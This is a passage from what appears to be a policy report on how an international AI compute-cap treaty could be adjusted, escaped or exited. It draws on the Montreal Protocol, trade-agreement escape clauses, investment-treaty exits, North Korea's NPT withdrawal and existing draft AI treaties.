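| London, 1990 | CFCs and halons: phase-out by 2000, in place of a 50 per cent cut and a freeze | 8 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out moved from 2000 to 1996 for CFCs and to 1994 for halons, and from 2005 to 1996 for methyl chloroform | 10 |
| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide: phase-out by 2010. Lower ceiling on HCFCs. First dates for both in developing countries | 8 |
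| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide: phase-out moved from 2010 to 2005, and set at 2015 for developing countries | 9 |
| Beijing, 1999 | Falling limits on what developed countries may still make to supply developing ones | 8 |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs: phase-out moved from 2030 to 2020, and from 2040 to 2030 for developing countries | 8 |
| Quito, 2018 | HCFCs: a few more permitted uses after phase-out | 7 |

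The first adjustments, adopted on 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Later adjustments have taken about as long, while amendments have taken two to three times as long and bound only some of the parties when they took effect.

| Amendment | What it added | Months from adoption to effect | Parties that had ratified by September 2007, out of 191 |
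|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform, a fund for developing countries | 25 | 186 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | HCFCs, methyl bromide and a related group of chemicals | 19 | 178 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Licences for trade in the chemicals | 26 | 157 |
| Beijing, 1999 | Bromochloromethane, further controls on HCFCs | 27 | 132 |
| Kigali, 2016 | HFCs, which replaced HCFCs but warm the climate | 27 | Not yet adopted |

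Almost eight years after the Beijing meeting, 59 parties had not accepted its amendment, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007). The United States ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2022, six years after the parties adopted it. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty, lists a decision on the status of the amendment's ratification as recently as 2025. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental treaties, describes a general risk that procedures protecting each state's consent can split the members into groups with different obligations.

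The Montreal Protocol reduces that risk by pressuring states that delay. Under Article 4, parties may not trade a listed chemical with states outside the treaty, and a state counts as outside for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. A compute agreement could apply similar pressure by making chip sales depend on accepting later amendments, but this would work only on states that still needed the chips.

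The parties appear never to have voted on an adjustment. In 2007 they discussed six proposals for a faster phase-out of HCFCs, first in an open group on the Monday and then in a smaller closed group from Tuesday to Friday. They reached a compromise on the Friday evening and adopted it that night. When they could not agree on exemptions for methyl bromide in 2003, they called the treaty's first extraordinary meeting for the following March. In 2005 they postponed a European proposal to adjust the methyl bromide dates for developing countries, so the existing dates stayed in place.

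The unused vote may still matter, because a state that expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle. Or governments may propose only adjustments that nearly everyone can accept. The record would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether a large state would obey an adjustment it had opposed.

In the 2007 talks, even a change to a technical schedule involved bargaining over who would pay. China's delegates pointed to a lack of alternative technologies and to economic harm. Developing countries were to freeze their HCFC consumption at a baseline level and then cut it. The United States wanted to base that level on 2008 and 2009, while many developing countries wanted 2009 and 2010 or later. The developing countries got the later years in return for larger cuts, and the parties also promised that the fund would cover their extra costs. China accepted the result but repeated its worries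 about the economic effects.

For a country whose consumption was growing by 10 per cent a year, the later baseline was 10 per cent higher. Because the parties chose it in 2007, a country could also raise its allowance by consuming more before the end of 2010. A compute agreement that based future chip allocations on future chip stocks would similarly reward stockpiling. Parties to a compute agreement should use a past year as the baseline, even if some of them think it unfair.

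### How the treaty dealt with changing power

In 1987 developed countries consumed most of the world's CFCs, and the voting rules favoured them. An adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least half of total consumption. Under the original text, reproduced in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), the cut to 50 per cent would apply unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. The tighter limit was therefore the default, and countries with just over a third of consumption could keep it in place.

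Developing countries used far smaller amounts of CFCs than developed countries, but their use was growing. China and India had not joined the Protocol. If hundreds of millions of their households had bought refrigerators that contained CFCs, the cuts elsewhere would have achieved much less. The two countries' bargaining power came from the damage they could do later by staying outside, so developed countries had reason to negotiate before that happened.

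The result was the London Amendment. Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) contains five provisions that bear on the balance between the two groups:

- It removed the weighting by consumption and put in its place the separate majorities of developing countries and other parties.
- It gave developing countries ten extra years to meet the limits on the newly listed chemicals, as they already had for the original ones. To qualify, a country had to consume less than 0.3 kg a head of the original chemicals each year.
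- It set up the Multilateral Fund, to which developed countries contribute, to pay the agreed extra costs of complying. By 2007 the fund had received pledges of over $2 billion.
- It recognised that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on this money and on access to technology. A country that could not comply because the help fell short could notify the secretariat, and the other parties could not start non-compliance proceedings against it before their next meeting.
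- It required the parties to review the position of developing countries by 1995.

The treaty also put pressure on countries to join, because parties had to stop buying the original chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop selling the chemicals to them in 1993. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The effects of the money, the votes and the trade ban are hard to separate because the countries faced all three together.

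The parties negotiated these changes to the treaty and could not have made them by adjustment. The changes also took effect at different times for different parties. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) records that 65 parties had ratified the London Amendment by July 1993. It prints the old voting rule in brackets beside the new one because the old rule had lapsed only for the states that had ratified. A vote on the Copenhagen adjustments in November 1992 would have raised the question of which rule applied.

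The review due by 1995 is the closest thing in the treaty to a renegotiation clause. The parties used it to keep developing countries on the slower London timetable, which gave those countries until 2010 to phase out CFCs. A later amendment also required the parties to use the adjustment procedure to set limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide for developing countries by 1 January 1996, and they did so on 7 December 1995. The fixed date made the parties negotiate, and because they used the adjustment procedure, they did not have to ratify the result.

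The two voting groups have gone out of date. China still belongs to the developing group, although it makes more HFCs than any other country. The Kigali Amendment accounted for some of the differences within this group by setting two timetables. Most developing countries had to freeze their use of HFCs in 2024, while India, Pakistan, Iran and several Gulf states have until 2028. A compute agreement with a fixed list of "chip suppliers" and "chip importers" would also go out of date, probably within a few years.

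The ozone agreement was also cheap. Developed countries could satisfy the main demands with about $2 billion over 17 years, because developing countries wanted working refrigerators and did not much care whether they used CFCs. A rising state that sees advanced AI as a source of military strength will be much harder to compensate.

### How fast a fixed FLOP cap loses its effect

Training efficiency is how much a developer can achieve with a given number of FLOP. If it improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C allows as much as a cap of C × gᵗ did when the agreement was signed. To keep the original effect, the parties would have to lower the cap to C ÷ gᵗ. The table shows both figures for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

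| Years after signature | Equivalent at signature, efficiency up 3 times a year | Cap needed to keep the original effect | Equivalent at signature, efficiency up 6 times a year | Cap needed to keep the original effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

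After three years, the unchanged cap has loosened by a factor of 27 at the slower rate and 216 at the faster one. At the slower rate, a training run within the cap could then achieve what would have taken somewhat more compute than GPT-4's training run with the methods available at signature. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given score had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is an improvement of 2.8 times a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the figure was about 4 times a year, though his guess may also include cheaper hardware. A rate of 6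 times a year is therefore on the high side but not absurd.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect slower erosion. It attributes most of the gain up to 2023 to developers' adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Small models improved much more slowly. If that pattern holds, a low cap would lose its effect more slowly than a high one. But these estimates are all from 2025 or earlier, and the rate may have risen since then if AI systems now help to improve AI methods.

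The agreement might itself change how fast methods improve. Researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments, which a cap would restrict. But a cap would also make better methods the only lawful way to build a stronger model, so companies would put more effort into finding them.

Montreal's timetable would be too slow for any of these rates. At least a year passes between when a proposal is circulated and when it takes effect, and in that year a compute cap would loosen by a factor of 3 at the slower rate or 6 at the faster one. Assessments may be four years apart, and over that time the cap would loosen by a factor of 81 or about 1,300. To keep the cap within a factor of two of its intended effect, the parties would have to revise it about every seven and a half months at the slower rate or every four and a half at the faster one.

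The parties could write a schedule for lowering the cap into the treaty, based on expected efficiency gains, and use adjustments to correct the forecast. Suppose the cap falls to a third of its previous level every year unless the parties decide otherwise. If efficiency actually improves fourfold a year, the cap will in effect have loosened by a factor of 2.4 after three years, compared with 64 for a fixed cap. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the scheduled cap will have loosened by a factor of 8 and a fixed cap by 216. This default resembles the 1987 rule on the 50 per cent cut, which would have applied unless a large majority stopped it.

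The parties could also weight FLOP the way the Protocol weights chemicals by ozone-depleting potential. They would cap "effective" FLOP, calculated by multiplying each run's actual FLOP by an efficiency factor that starts at 1. If the factor rose to 3, a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would count as 1.5 × 10²⁴ and exceed the cap. For ordinary training, this is the same as dividing the cap by 3, but the parties could set a higher factor for methods that get more out of each FLOP, such as training a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

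Lowering the cap makes it harder to enforce. The sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 27 days to reach 3.7 × 10²² and a little over three days to reach 4.6 × 10²¹. To keep the two-year margin, the parties would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters, which would fall to a single chip after about two and a half years at the slower rate. Inspectors would then have to track individual chips in universities and small companies, which would be difficult even if an adjustment procedure kept the limits up to date.

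### Who would measure the progress

The Montreal Protocol has separate panels on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The panels can rely on evidence that no government controls, since scientists measure the chemicals in the air from sites in many countries. They can also draw on engineers from industry, where companies that sell substitutes usually have an interest in tighter limits.

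Training efficiency is much harder to observe from outside, because AI companies keep their best methods secret. Each year, a panel could train a reference model to a fixed score with the best published methods and count the FLOP used. This would be fairly cheap and repeatable, but it would understate progress whenever companies were ahead of the published research. Records of training runs in monitored data centres would give a better figure, but they would also show the panel's members which state had the better methods, which neither Washington nor Beijing would readily allow. The UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its job is to summarise existing research, and it has no access to companies' records.

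The panel would also have to choose whose progress to measure. Suppose that after two years the leading state gets 9 times as much from each FLOP as it did at signature, and the rising state 3 times as much. If the parties cut the cap ninefold, the leading state can still build what it could at signature, but the rising state can build only what a third of the original cap allowed. If they cut it threefold, the rising state can build what it could at signature, and the leading state has the equivalent of three times the original cap. Both figures are technically defensible, so each state would probably argue for the one that helped it. An adjustment meant to correct for technical progress would then affect the balance of power.

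Chemical companies' progress helped governments tighten the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, because cheaper substitutes lowered the cost of compliance. Progress in AI makes a compute cap harder to tighten, because better training methods raise the value of each FLOP the cap forbids, and every cut takes away a gain that some company has just made.

### Whether the United States and China would accept being outvoted

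In an agreement between two states, neither can outvote the other. An adjustment procedure would still let them change a cap without ratifying the change, which matters in the United States because a treaty amendment normally needs two-thirds of the Senate. It could also determine what happens when the two governments disagree. If a joint panel's new cap applied unless both governments rejected it, one government alone could keep a tighter cap in place. If either government could block the new cap, the old one would stay whenever they disagreed.

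With more parties, the United States and China could each lose a vote even under Montreal's separate majorities. The United States might be grouped with other chip-supplying states, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which could outvote it. The other importers could outvote China in the same way. Both countries would probably insist on a veto over any change to the cap.

There is some evidence for that expectation in other treaties:

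- In the UN climate talks the parties cannot vote on contentious matters, because oil producers such as Saudi Arabia have resisted it, according to The Energy Mix, a news site on energy and climate. Each government therefore has something close to a veto.
- Members of the International Whaling Commission can change catch limits by a three-quarters majority, but a government that objects in time does not have to comply. When the majority voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, Norway objected, and its boats still hunt whales.
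- The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quick procedure for technical changes to its lists. In 2019 the parties used it to propose adding the Novichok nerve agents, a year after Britain had accused Russia of using one in Salisbury. Russia objected, which sent the matter to a full conference. It joined a consensus there once the others had also accepted a version of its own proposal.

The third case is the most encouraging, because hostile great powers updated a list of weapons within about a year. But they did it by consensus, and Russia gave up little that it would admit to wanting.

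The United States accepted binding adjustments in the ozone treaty. In 1990 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the US timetable whenever the parties to the protocol agreed on a faster one. But American companies were among the leaders in substitutes, and the government could expect to be among the states asking for tighter limits. It could also leave on a year's notice. Since an adjustment takes effect after six months, an outvoted state that gave notice at once would have had to comply with it for only about half a year.

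An outvoted superpower could leave a compute agreement in the same way, so the adjustment procedure would be useful mainly in routine cases, when both superpowers want to keep the cap effective and need a quick way to agree on the figure.

### Loosening a limit

Article 2(9) does not restrict adjustments to tightening, and the parties have once used one mainly to loosen a limit. The 2007 adjustment let developed countries keep consuming HCFCs after 2020, at up to 0.5 per cent of the baseline, to service existing refrigeration and air conditioning. In 2018 the parties added three more uses (servicing fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns) and allowed themselves to approve other essential uses. The United Nations sent out the notice on 21 December 2018, and the change took effect on 21 June 2019 (*Adoption of Adjustments*, 2018).

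The parties had prepared for the 2018 loosening in 2007, when they agreed to consider essential uses by 2015 and to review the servicing allowance in the same year. Their 2018 decision, published by the Ozone Secretariat, also cites an expert report that found a continuing need for HCFCs in a few specialised uses. The loosening was small and supported by evidence, and the chemicals were already being phased out, so we can't infer from it how the parties would treat a request to double a limit that mattered.

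A compute agreement would need some way to loosen its cap. Safety methods might improve enough to make larger runs acceptable, or efficiency might stall while the cap kept falling on schedule. Without one, governments that fear being stuck with an ever-tighter limit would also ask for a higher initial cap. But if a simple majority could raise the cap, a state that had joined because it feared unrestricted AI could lose that protection within six months.

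The parties could make the compute cap easier to lower than to raise. A scheduled or panel-recommended cut would take effect unless both the United States and China rejected it, while any increase would need the consent of both. Article 2(11) of the Montreal Protocol lets any party adopt stricter limits than the treaty requires, and the same rule in a compute agreement would let a cautious state go further on its own. The state that expects to gain most from larger training runs may refuse to sign on these terms unless the first cap is generous or the agreement is easy to leave.

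## Escape and withdrawal clauses

An adjustment changes a limit for every party, while an escape clause is meant to give relief to one state facing an emergency that the others do not share. Trade agreements have relied on escape clauses for decades, and economists have worked out roughly what a state should give up in return for using one.

### The price of a temporary escape

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) models two identical countries that trade with each other every year. Each government wants to please consumers, who gain from low trade barriers, and firms, which gain from high barriers at home and low ones abroad. The political influence of firms varies at random from year to year.

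1. The two governments first agree on a penalty for using the escape clause.
2. Each year, a government learns how strong the pressure for protection is at home. It does not know the pressure abroad or in later years.
3. It can keep its barriers low, raise them and pay the penalty, or raise them without paying.
4. If it pays, the other government tolerates the barriers and cooperation continues. If it doesn't pay, the other government never cooperates with it again.

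Without an escape clause, the agreement is safe only if

largest possible gain from cheating in one year < δ ÷ (1 − δ) × (P − N).

P is the average yearly payoff from cooperating, N is the payoff without an agreement, and δ is the discount factor. The right side is what future cooperation is worth today. One exceptional year can push the left side above it. An escape clause helps because a government under pressure gets its high barriers whether it uses the clause or cheats, so it compares only the penalty with the value of staying in the agreement.

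The same reasoning applies to a compute agreement. In this invented example, two states each get 50 a year when both keep to the cap, and 35 without an agreement. In an ordinary year, a state would gain 4 by exceeding the cap. In one year out of five, it has an emergency, such as a wave of cyberattacks, and would gain 80 by doing so. The two states never have emergencies in the same year, and whenever one exceeds the cap, the other loses 20. With δ = 0.8, an income of 1 a year starting next year is worth 4 today. Without an escape clause, future cooperation is worth 4 × (50 − 35) = 60, less than the 80 gained by exceeding the cap, so a state breaks the agreement in its first emergency.

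| Penalty | Ordinary year | Emergency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | State exceeds the cap and pays | State exceeds the cap and pays | The cap limits nothing |
| 4 to 60 | State complies | State exceeds the cap and pays | The agreement lasts |
| Above 60 | State complies | State leaves for good | The agreement ends in the first emergency |

The upper limit is 60 because at that penalty the agreement is worth an average of 50 + (80 − 60) ÷ 5 − 20 ÷ 5 = 50 a year to each state. Staying is then worth 60 more than leaving, which equals the penalty the state must pay to stay. If the penalty goes to the other state as compensation, 20 would be a sensible level, because a state would then exceed the cap only when it gained more than its partner lost. Rosendorff and Milner note that this resembles a theory in contract law that favours letting a party break a contract if it pays for the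 damage.

No one has to force a state to pay for using an escape clause, because the state pays in order to preserve the agreement. An international body only has to verify the payment and inform the other parties.

The history of trade rules fits the prediction that governments use escapes more when they have to give up less in return. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept retaliation. Governments used it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used anti-dumping duties, which required no compensation, over 2,000 times in the three decades after 1970. Trade negotiators then reduced the penalty for using the main clause by ruling out retaliation for the first three years. Anti-dumping duties also have a different legal purpose, so the compensation rule may not explain the whole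 difference.

Arms control treaties rarely have escape clauses. Rosendorff and Milner find none in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles or most of the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. They suggest this is because leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. Another likely reason is that the effects of some suspensions are hard to undo. A government can remove a tariff when an emergency ends, but a model it trained above the cap would still exist, and inspectors could never be certain that it had deleted every copy. An escape clause in a compute agreement would therefore suit a temporary need to run more copies of existing models, for example to find and repair software flaws, better than a need to train a larger one.

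### When the change is permanent

Rosendorff and Milner think that sunset clauses and planned renegotiation are more burdensome than escape clauses, so governments use them less. They also expect talks on a whole agreement to fail more often. They do not test these claims, because their model does not include renegotiation. It is doubtful that governments use sunset clauses less outside trade, since Koremenos found that the typical agreement in her random sample has a limited duration.

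Using an escape clause probably costs a state less than renegotiating when an emergency is temporary. Suppose each year of escape costs 20 and each round of talks costs 15. In a one-year emergency, the state pays 20 to escape, or 30 for one round of talks to loosen the cap and another to restore it. If the change is permanent, the state pays 20 every year to escape but only 15 once to renegotiate. In the model, each year's pressure is independent of the year before, so shocks never last. But a state that has built its own chip factories will still have them next year.

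A power shift also changes which penalties work. In the example, as a state's outside option improves, the highest penalty that keeps it in the agreement falls.

| Rising state's outside option | Highest penalty it would pay to stay |
|---|---|
| 35 | 60 |
| 40 | 49 |
| 45 | 38 |
| 50 | 27 |

A penalty of 50 would work at signature, but once the rising state's outside option had reached 40, that penalty would drive the state out in its next emergency. If the penalty were a cut in the state's chip allocation, it would shrink automatically as the state came to need fewer foreign chips. This would keep the penalty low enough that the state stayed in the agreement, but it might eventually become so low that the state used the clause every year. An escape clause therefore can't replace renegotiation when power is shifting, though it could keep an emergency from ending the agreement between reviews.

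### What the law allows by default

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the general rules on leaving a treaty. China is a party. The United States signed it but never ratified it, although the US government accepts many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

- Article 54 lets a party leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.
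- Article 56 covers treaties with no provision on leaving. A party may not withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A party that has this right must give at least twelve months' notice.
- Article 62 lets a party leave, or suspend the treaty, after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform.
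- Article 70 releases a departing state from future obligations but not from responsibility for earlier violations.

Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, describes Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties as a presumption against withdrawal. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN Secretariat replied that North Korea could not leave without the consent of every other party. The parties to a compute agreement with no withdrawal clause could argue at length about whether its nature implied a right to leave.

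A rising state might instead claim under Article 62 that it accepted the cap only because it needed chips, and that it no longer needs them. The claim would probably fail. Governments already discuss China's falling dependence on foreign chips in public, so the parties could hardly say they had not foreseen it. The change must also make performance "something essentially different" from what the party originally undertook, as the International Court of Justice held in a 1973 case about Icelandic fishing limits. Here the cap would still forbid the same training runs, and only the benefit the state received in return would have shrunk.

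A renegotiation clause would weaken the claim further. In 1997 the same court considered a treaty under which Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to dam the Danube. Hungary argued that the end of communism, the project's falling economic value and new environmental knowledge had fundamentally changed the circumstances. The court disagreed, partly because the treaty let the parties take new knowledge into account. A state that had agreed to reopen the terms when its chip dependence fell could not easily argue that the agreement had not provided for the fall.

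*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) explains that international lawyers generally read such claims narrowly and treat most one-sided departures from a treaty as breaches. Neither Washington nor Beijing accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a judge might never rule on a dispute over a compute agreement. The rules would still affect how other governments judged a state that stopped complying.

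### Leaving in order to renegotiate

Since the law gives a dissatisfied state little help, its bargaining power depends largely on whether it can leave. Helfer gives examples of states that left an organisation to change it. The United States quit UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984 and returned in 2003 after the agency had dealt with American complaints. When the United States and the European Communities joined the new World Trade Organization, they withdrew from the old GATT. Developing countries that wanted to keep the GATT's benefits then had to accept a wider package of rules that favoured American and European interests. A leading state could likewise leave a compute agreement and offer chips only to states that signed a new one.

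Investment treaties provide most of the statistical evidence. In these treaties, two states typically promise to protect each other's investors, and a foreign investor who thinks a government has broken that promise can sue it before an international tribunal. Poorer countries signed many of these treaties to attract capital and later found them costly. By 2010, governments had renegotiated 177 of the more than 2,000 investment treaties in force. Countries that had faced more lawsuits were more likely to renegotiate, even after controlling for many political and economic factors. Governments had often signed vague texts and learned what they meant only when investors sued, much as the parties in Koremenos's first model learn how an agreement divides the gains.

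Lawsuits do not explain why some heavily sued governments have done so little about their investment treaties. Argentina has faced 62 cases, more than any other country, but has ended none of its treaties and renegotiated only one. Huikuri (2022), in *Constraints and Incentives in the Investment Regime*, suggests that a weaker partner can act on its grievances only if its bargaining power has improved since it signed. She followed 2,623 treaties from 1962 to 2019 and measured, for each year, how much the gap between the partners' GDPs had changed since signing. She estimated whether grievances were more likely to lead the weaker state to end or change a treaty when the gap had narrowed.

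Lawsuits against the weaker state made a treaty slightly more likely to end or change if that state had gained ground since signature. Between 1995, when South Africa signed its treaty with Germany, and 2014, when it ended the treaty, the ratio of the two countries' GDPs shrank by about 28 per cent. In a pair with a shift of that size, each additional lawsuit raised the yearly chance that the treaty would end or change by 0.2 percentage points. At that rate, ten lawsuits would add 2 points a year, or about an 18 per cent chance over ten years. In the few pairs where the weaker state had gained far more ground, such as China and Denmark, each lawsuit added 0.6 points. Where the gap had widened slightly, there was no clear effect. A narrower gap without a grievance had no consistent effect.

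When Huikuri analyzed exit and renegotiation separately, lawsuits combined with a narrower gap predicted unilateral exit but not renegotiation. Renegotiation was more likely when the stronger state had been sued, had grown faster or had a more capable bureaucracy. She explains that renegotiation needs the consent of a partner who is usually content with the old terms, so exit is often the weaker state's only realistic choice. The six-year example also predicts exit by a rising state under fixed terms. However, GDP is a crude measure of bargaining power, and governments can drop an investment treaty at far less risk than a limit on AI.

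Wu argues that some of these exits begin a renegotiation. In May 2015 Indonesia announced that it would not renew its treaty with Singapore, its largest foreign investor. An official said that partners who wanted longer protection would have to negotiate a new treaty. Singapore's government wanted to settle the matter quickly for the sake of its investors, and the two countries signed a new treaty in 2018. In Huikuri's data an exit like this may count as an alternative to renegotiation, although it led to one.

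Wu's statistical test is less convincing than the case. Of the 473 treaties in the sample, governments ended 160 unilaterally, but the main regressions use at most 138 observations. They compare unilateral exit with other ways of ending or replacing a treaty. In the simplest regression, each place that the poorer partner gained in the World Bank's ranking of business conditions raised the odds of a unilateral exit by about 7 per cent. The bank abandoned that ranking in 2021 because of data irregularities.

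Rising states sometimes want stronger obligations. As Chinese companies began investing abroad, Beijing negotiated treaties that gave investors stronger protection, including wider access to international tribunals. If China caught up in AI and had more to fear from other countries' models than to gain from its own freedom, it might similarly want tighter limits.

### What could outlast a withdrawal

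When Indonesia's investment treaty with Singapore ended in June 2016, its survival clause protected existing investments for another ten years. Such clauses last from 5 to 20 years, and according to Wu they apply automatically only after a unilateral exit. Capital-exporting states wanted them so that a host government could not attract a factory and then immediately drop its promises. The clauses don't protect investors who arrive after the exit, so Indonesia still had something to bargain with.

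Wu also claims that a long survival clause can encourage exits, because a government can then pressure its partner without an immediate break. The paper's main regression table has no variable for the clause's length, so the claim rests on Wu's reasoning and the Indonesian case.

A leading state that supplies chips has a similar worry, because the chips remain useful after the buyer leaves. American nuclear cooperation agreements deal with this by keeping inspections in force for as long as the buyer holds the material or equipment, even after the agreement has ended. They usually also let the United States demand its exports back if the buyer tests a nuclear device. A survival clause in a compute agreement could keep four things in force:

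- The register of chips and the inspectors' right to count them.
- Conditions on chips that the leading state supplied under the agreement, such as a ban on using them for training runs above the old cap.
- The duty to keep secret what inspectors learned about each side's data centres and training methods.
- The channel for reporting serious incidents.

The training cap itself would be a poor choice for an obligation that continues after withdrawal. If the cap still bound a state for ten years after it left, withdrawal would have little effect, and a rising state that expected this would probably refuse to sign. The rules on supplied chips could continue for a much shorter time than the protections in investment treaties do, perhaps four or five years, because newer chips would soon make the old ones unimportant.

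Although a survival clause cannot force a state to admit inspectors, a state that expelled them while the clause was in force would be openly breaking a promise. Without the clause, it could say that the inspectors' mandate had ended. For the clause to look fair, the leading state would also need continuing duties, such as delivering chips the other state had already paid for and providing software repairs.

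### North Korea's withdrawal and the length of notice

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea joined in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and they asked to visit two more sites. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect.

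In late 2002, after the United States had accused it of a secret uranium programme, North Korea expelled the nuclear inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993. Many governments rejected this because a new notice would have run until April. The treaty's members have never formally decided whether North Korea left. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

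Under Article 70, North Korea remained responsible for violations it committed while it was a member, but its withdrawal made them harder to pursue. Inspectors could no longer check its plutonium, and diplomats argued about whether it was still a member as well as about what it had hidden. North Korea also kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods that inspectors had been monitoring, from which it could extract plutonium for several bombs. A state could do much the same with a compute agreement by secretly training a model above the cap and then giving proper notice before anyone found out.

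A longer notice period would make it harder for a state to break the agreement and withdraw before it is caught. Suppose inspectors audit each data centre every six months. A state could begin a forbidden run the day after an audit, give three months' notice at once and leave the agreement before the next audit. With twelve months' notice, it would face at least one more audit while still bound. The other party would also have more time to prepare, and a new government might cancel the withdrawal. According to Helfer, Koremenos found longer notice periods in treaties that address enforcement problems, which suggests that negotiators find such reasoning persuasive.

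A notice period delays only a state that respects it. North Korea did not wait out the three months required by the NPT, and it would not have waited twelve months either. Long notice may even encourage secret cheating, since a government that badly wants a larger model may be unwilling to wait two years to withdraw legally. Long notice also makes leaving harder, so on Meyer's account a rising state will want something in return before it signs. It also binds the state that stays, which might have to observe the cap for a year while it suspects that its partner has stopped.

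Careful drafting can solve part of this problem. The notice period could run only while inspectors have full access, and exclude days from an earlier, cancelled notice. If the departing state shut the inspectors out, the other party could suspend its own obligations immediately. North Korea would probably have ignored these rules too, but other governments would have had no reason to doubt that it was still bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003.

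## What draft AI treaties say about changing or ending their limits

No government has yet negotiated clauses like these for AI, but several researchers have drafted some. The most detailed draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and gives the United States and China the leading role. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is shorter and open to all states. It would regulate training above 10²¹ FLOP and ban it above 10²⁴.

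Two other proposals contain terms but no full treaty text. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would export the most advanced chips only to states that comply with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when the parties should relax or end a limit on training compute, assuming that the NATO states and China have signed.

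| | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Miotti | Finke | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | No clause | Five years, plus two if the parties agree | No clause |
| How thresholds change | An expert body proposes changes, which the US or China can veto; emergency changes last 30 days without approval | Parties review them yearly; a future agency would adjust them | The limit rises when agreed conditions are met | No procedure |
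| Amendment | Consensus of an Executive Council, at first the US and China | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Review | Every three years | At least yearly | At the end of year five | No fixed date |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months | No clause |
| Duties on exit | Give up chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | None | None | None |

### Lowering the limits as methods improve

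The proposals differ on which way a threshold should move. MIRI and Miotti expect to lower theirs as developers learn to do more with each FLOP. Belfield describes a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in domestic regulation that governments intend to raise over time, so that it still covers only a few of the largest models. A threshold used to decide whom to inspect can rise with the largest training runs, but one meant to prevent a dangerous capability has to fall as methods improve.

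Under MIRI's draft, an expert organisation called the Coalition Technical Body proposes new thresholds, and either member of the Executive Council can veto them. In an emergency, the organisation's Director-General can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it by consensus.

This emergency power would be useful after a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. If that happened again, the Director-General could lower the cap from 10²⁴ to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP the same day. But a superpower that wanted to use the new method could withhold its approval, and the old cap would return after 30 days. It is unclear whether a Council member could veto the cut sooner.

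MIRI's commentary presents the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. The rule does protect the written figure, but a cap that stays at 10²⁴ FLOP becomes looser as methods improve, by a factor of three a year on the historical trend MIRI uses. A state that wants weaker limits therefore only has to block the next cut, unless the parties let recommended cuts take effect by default.

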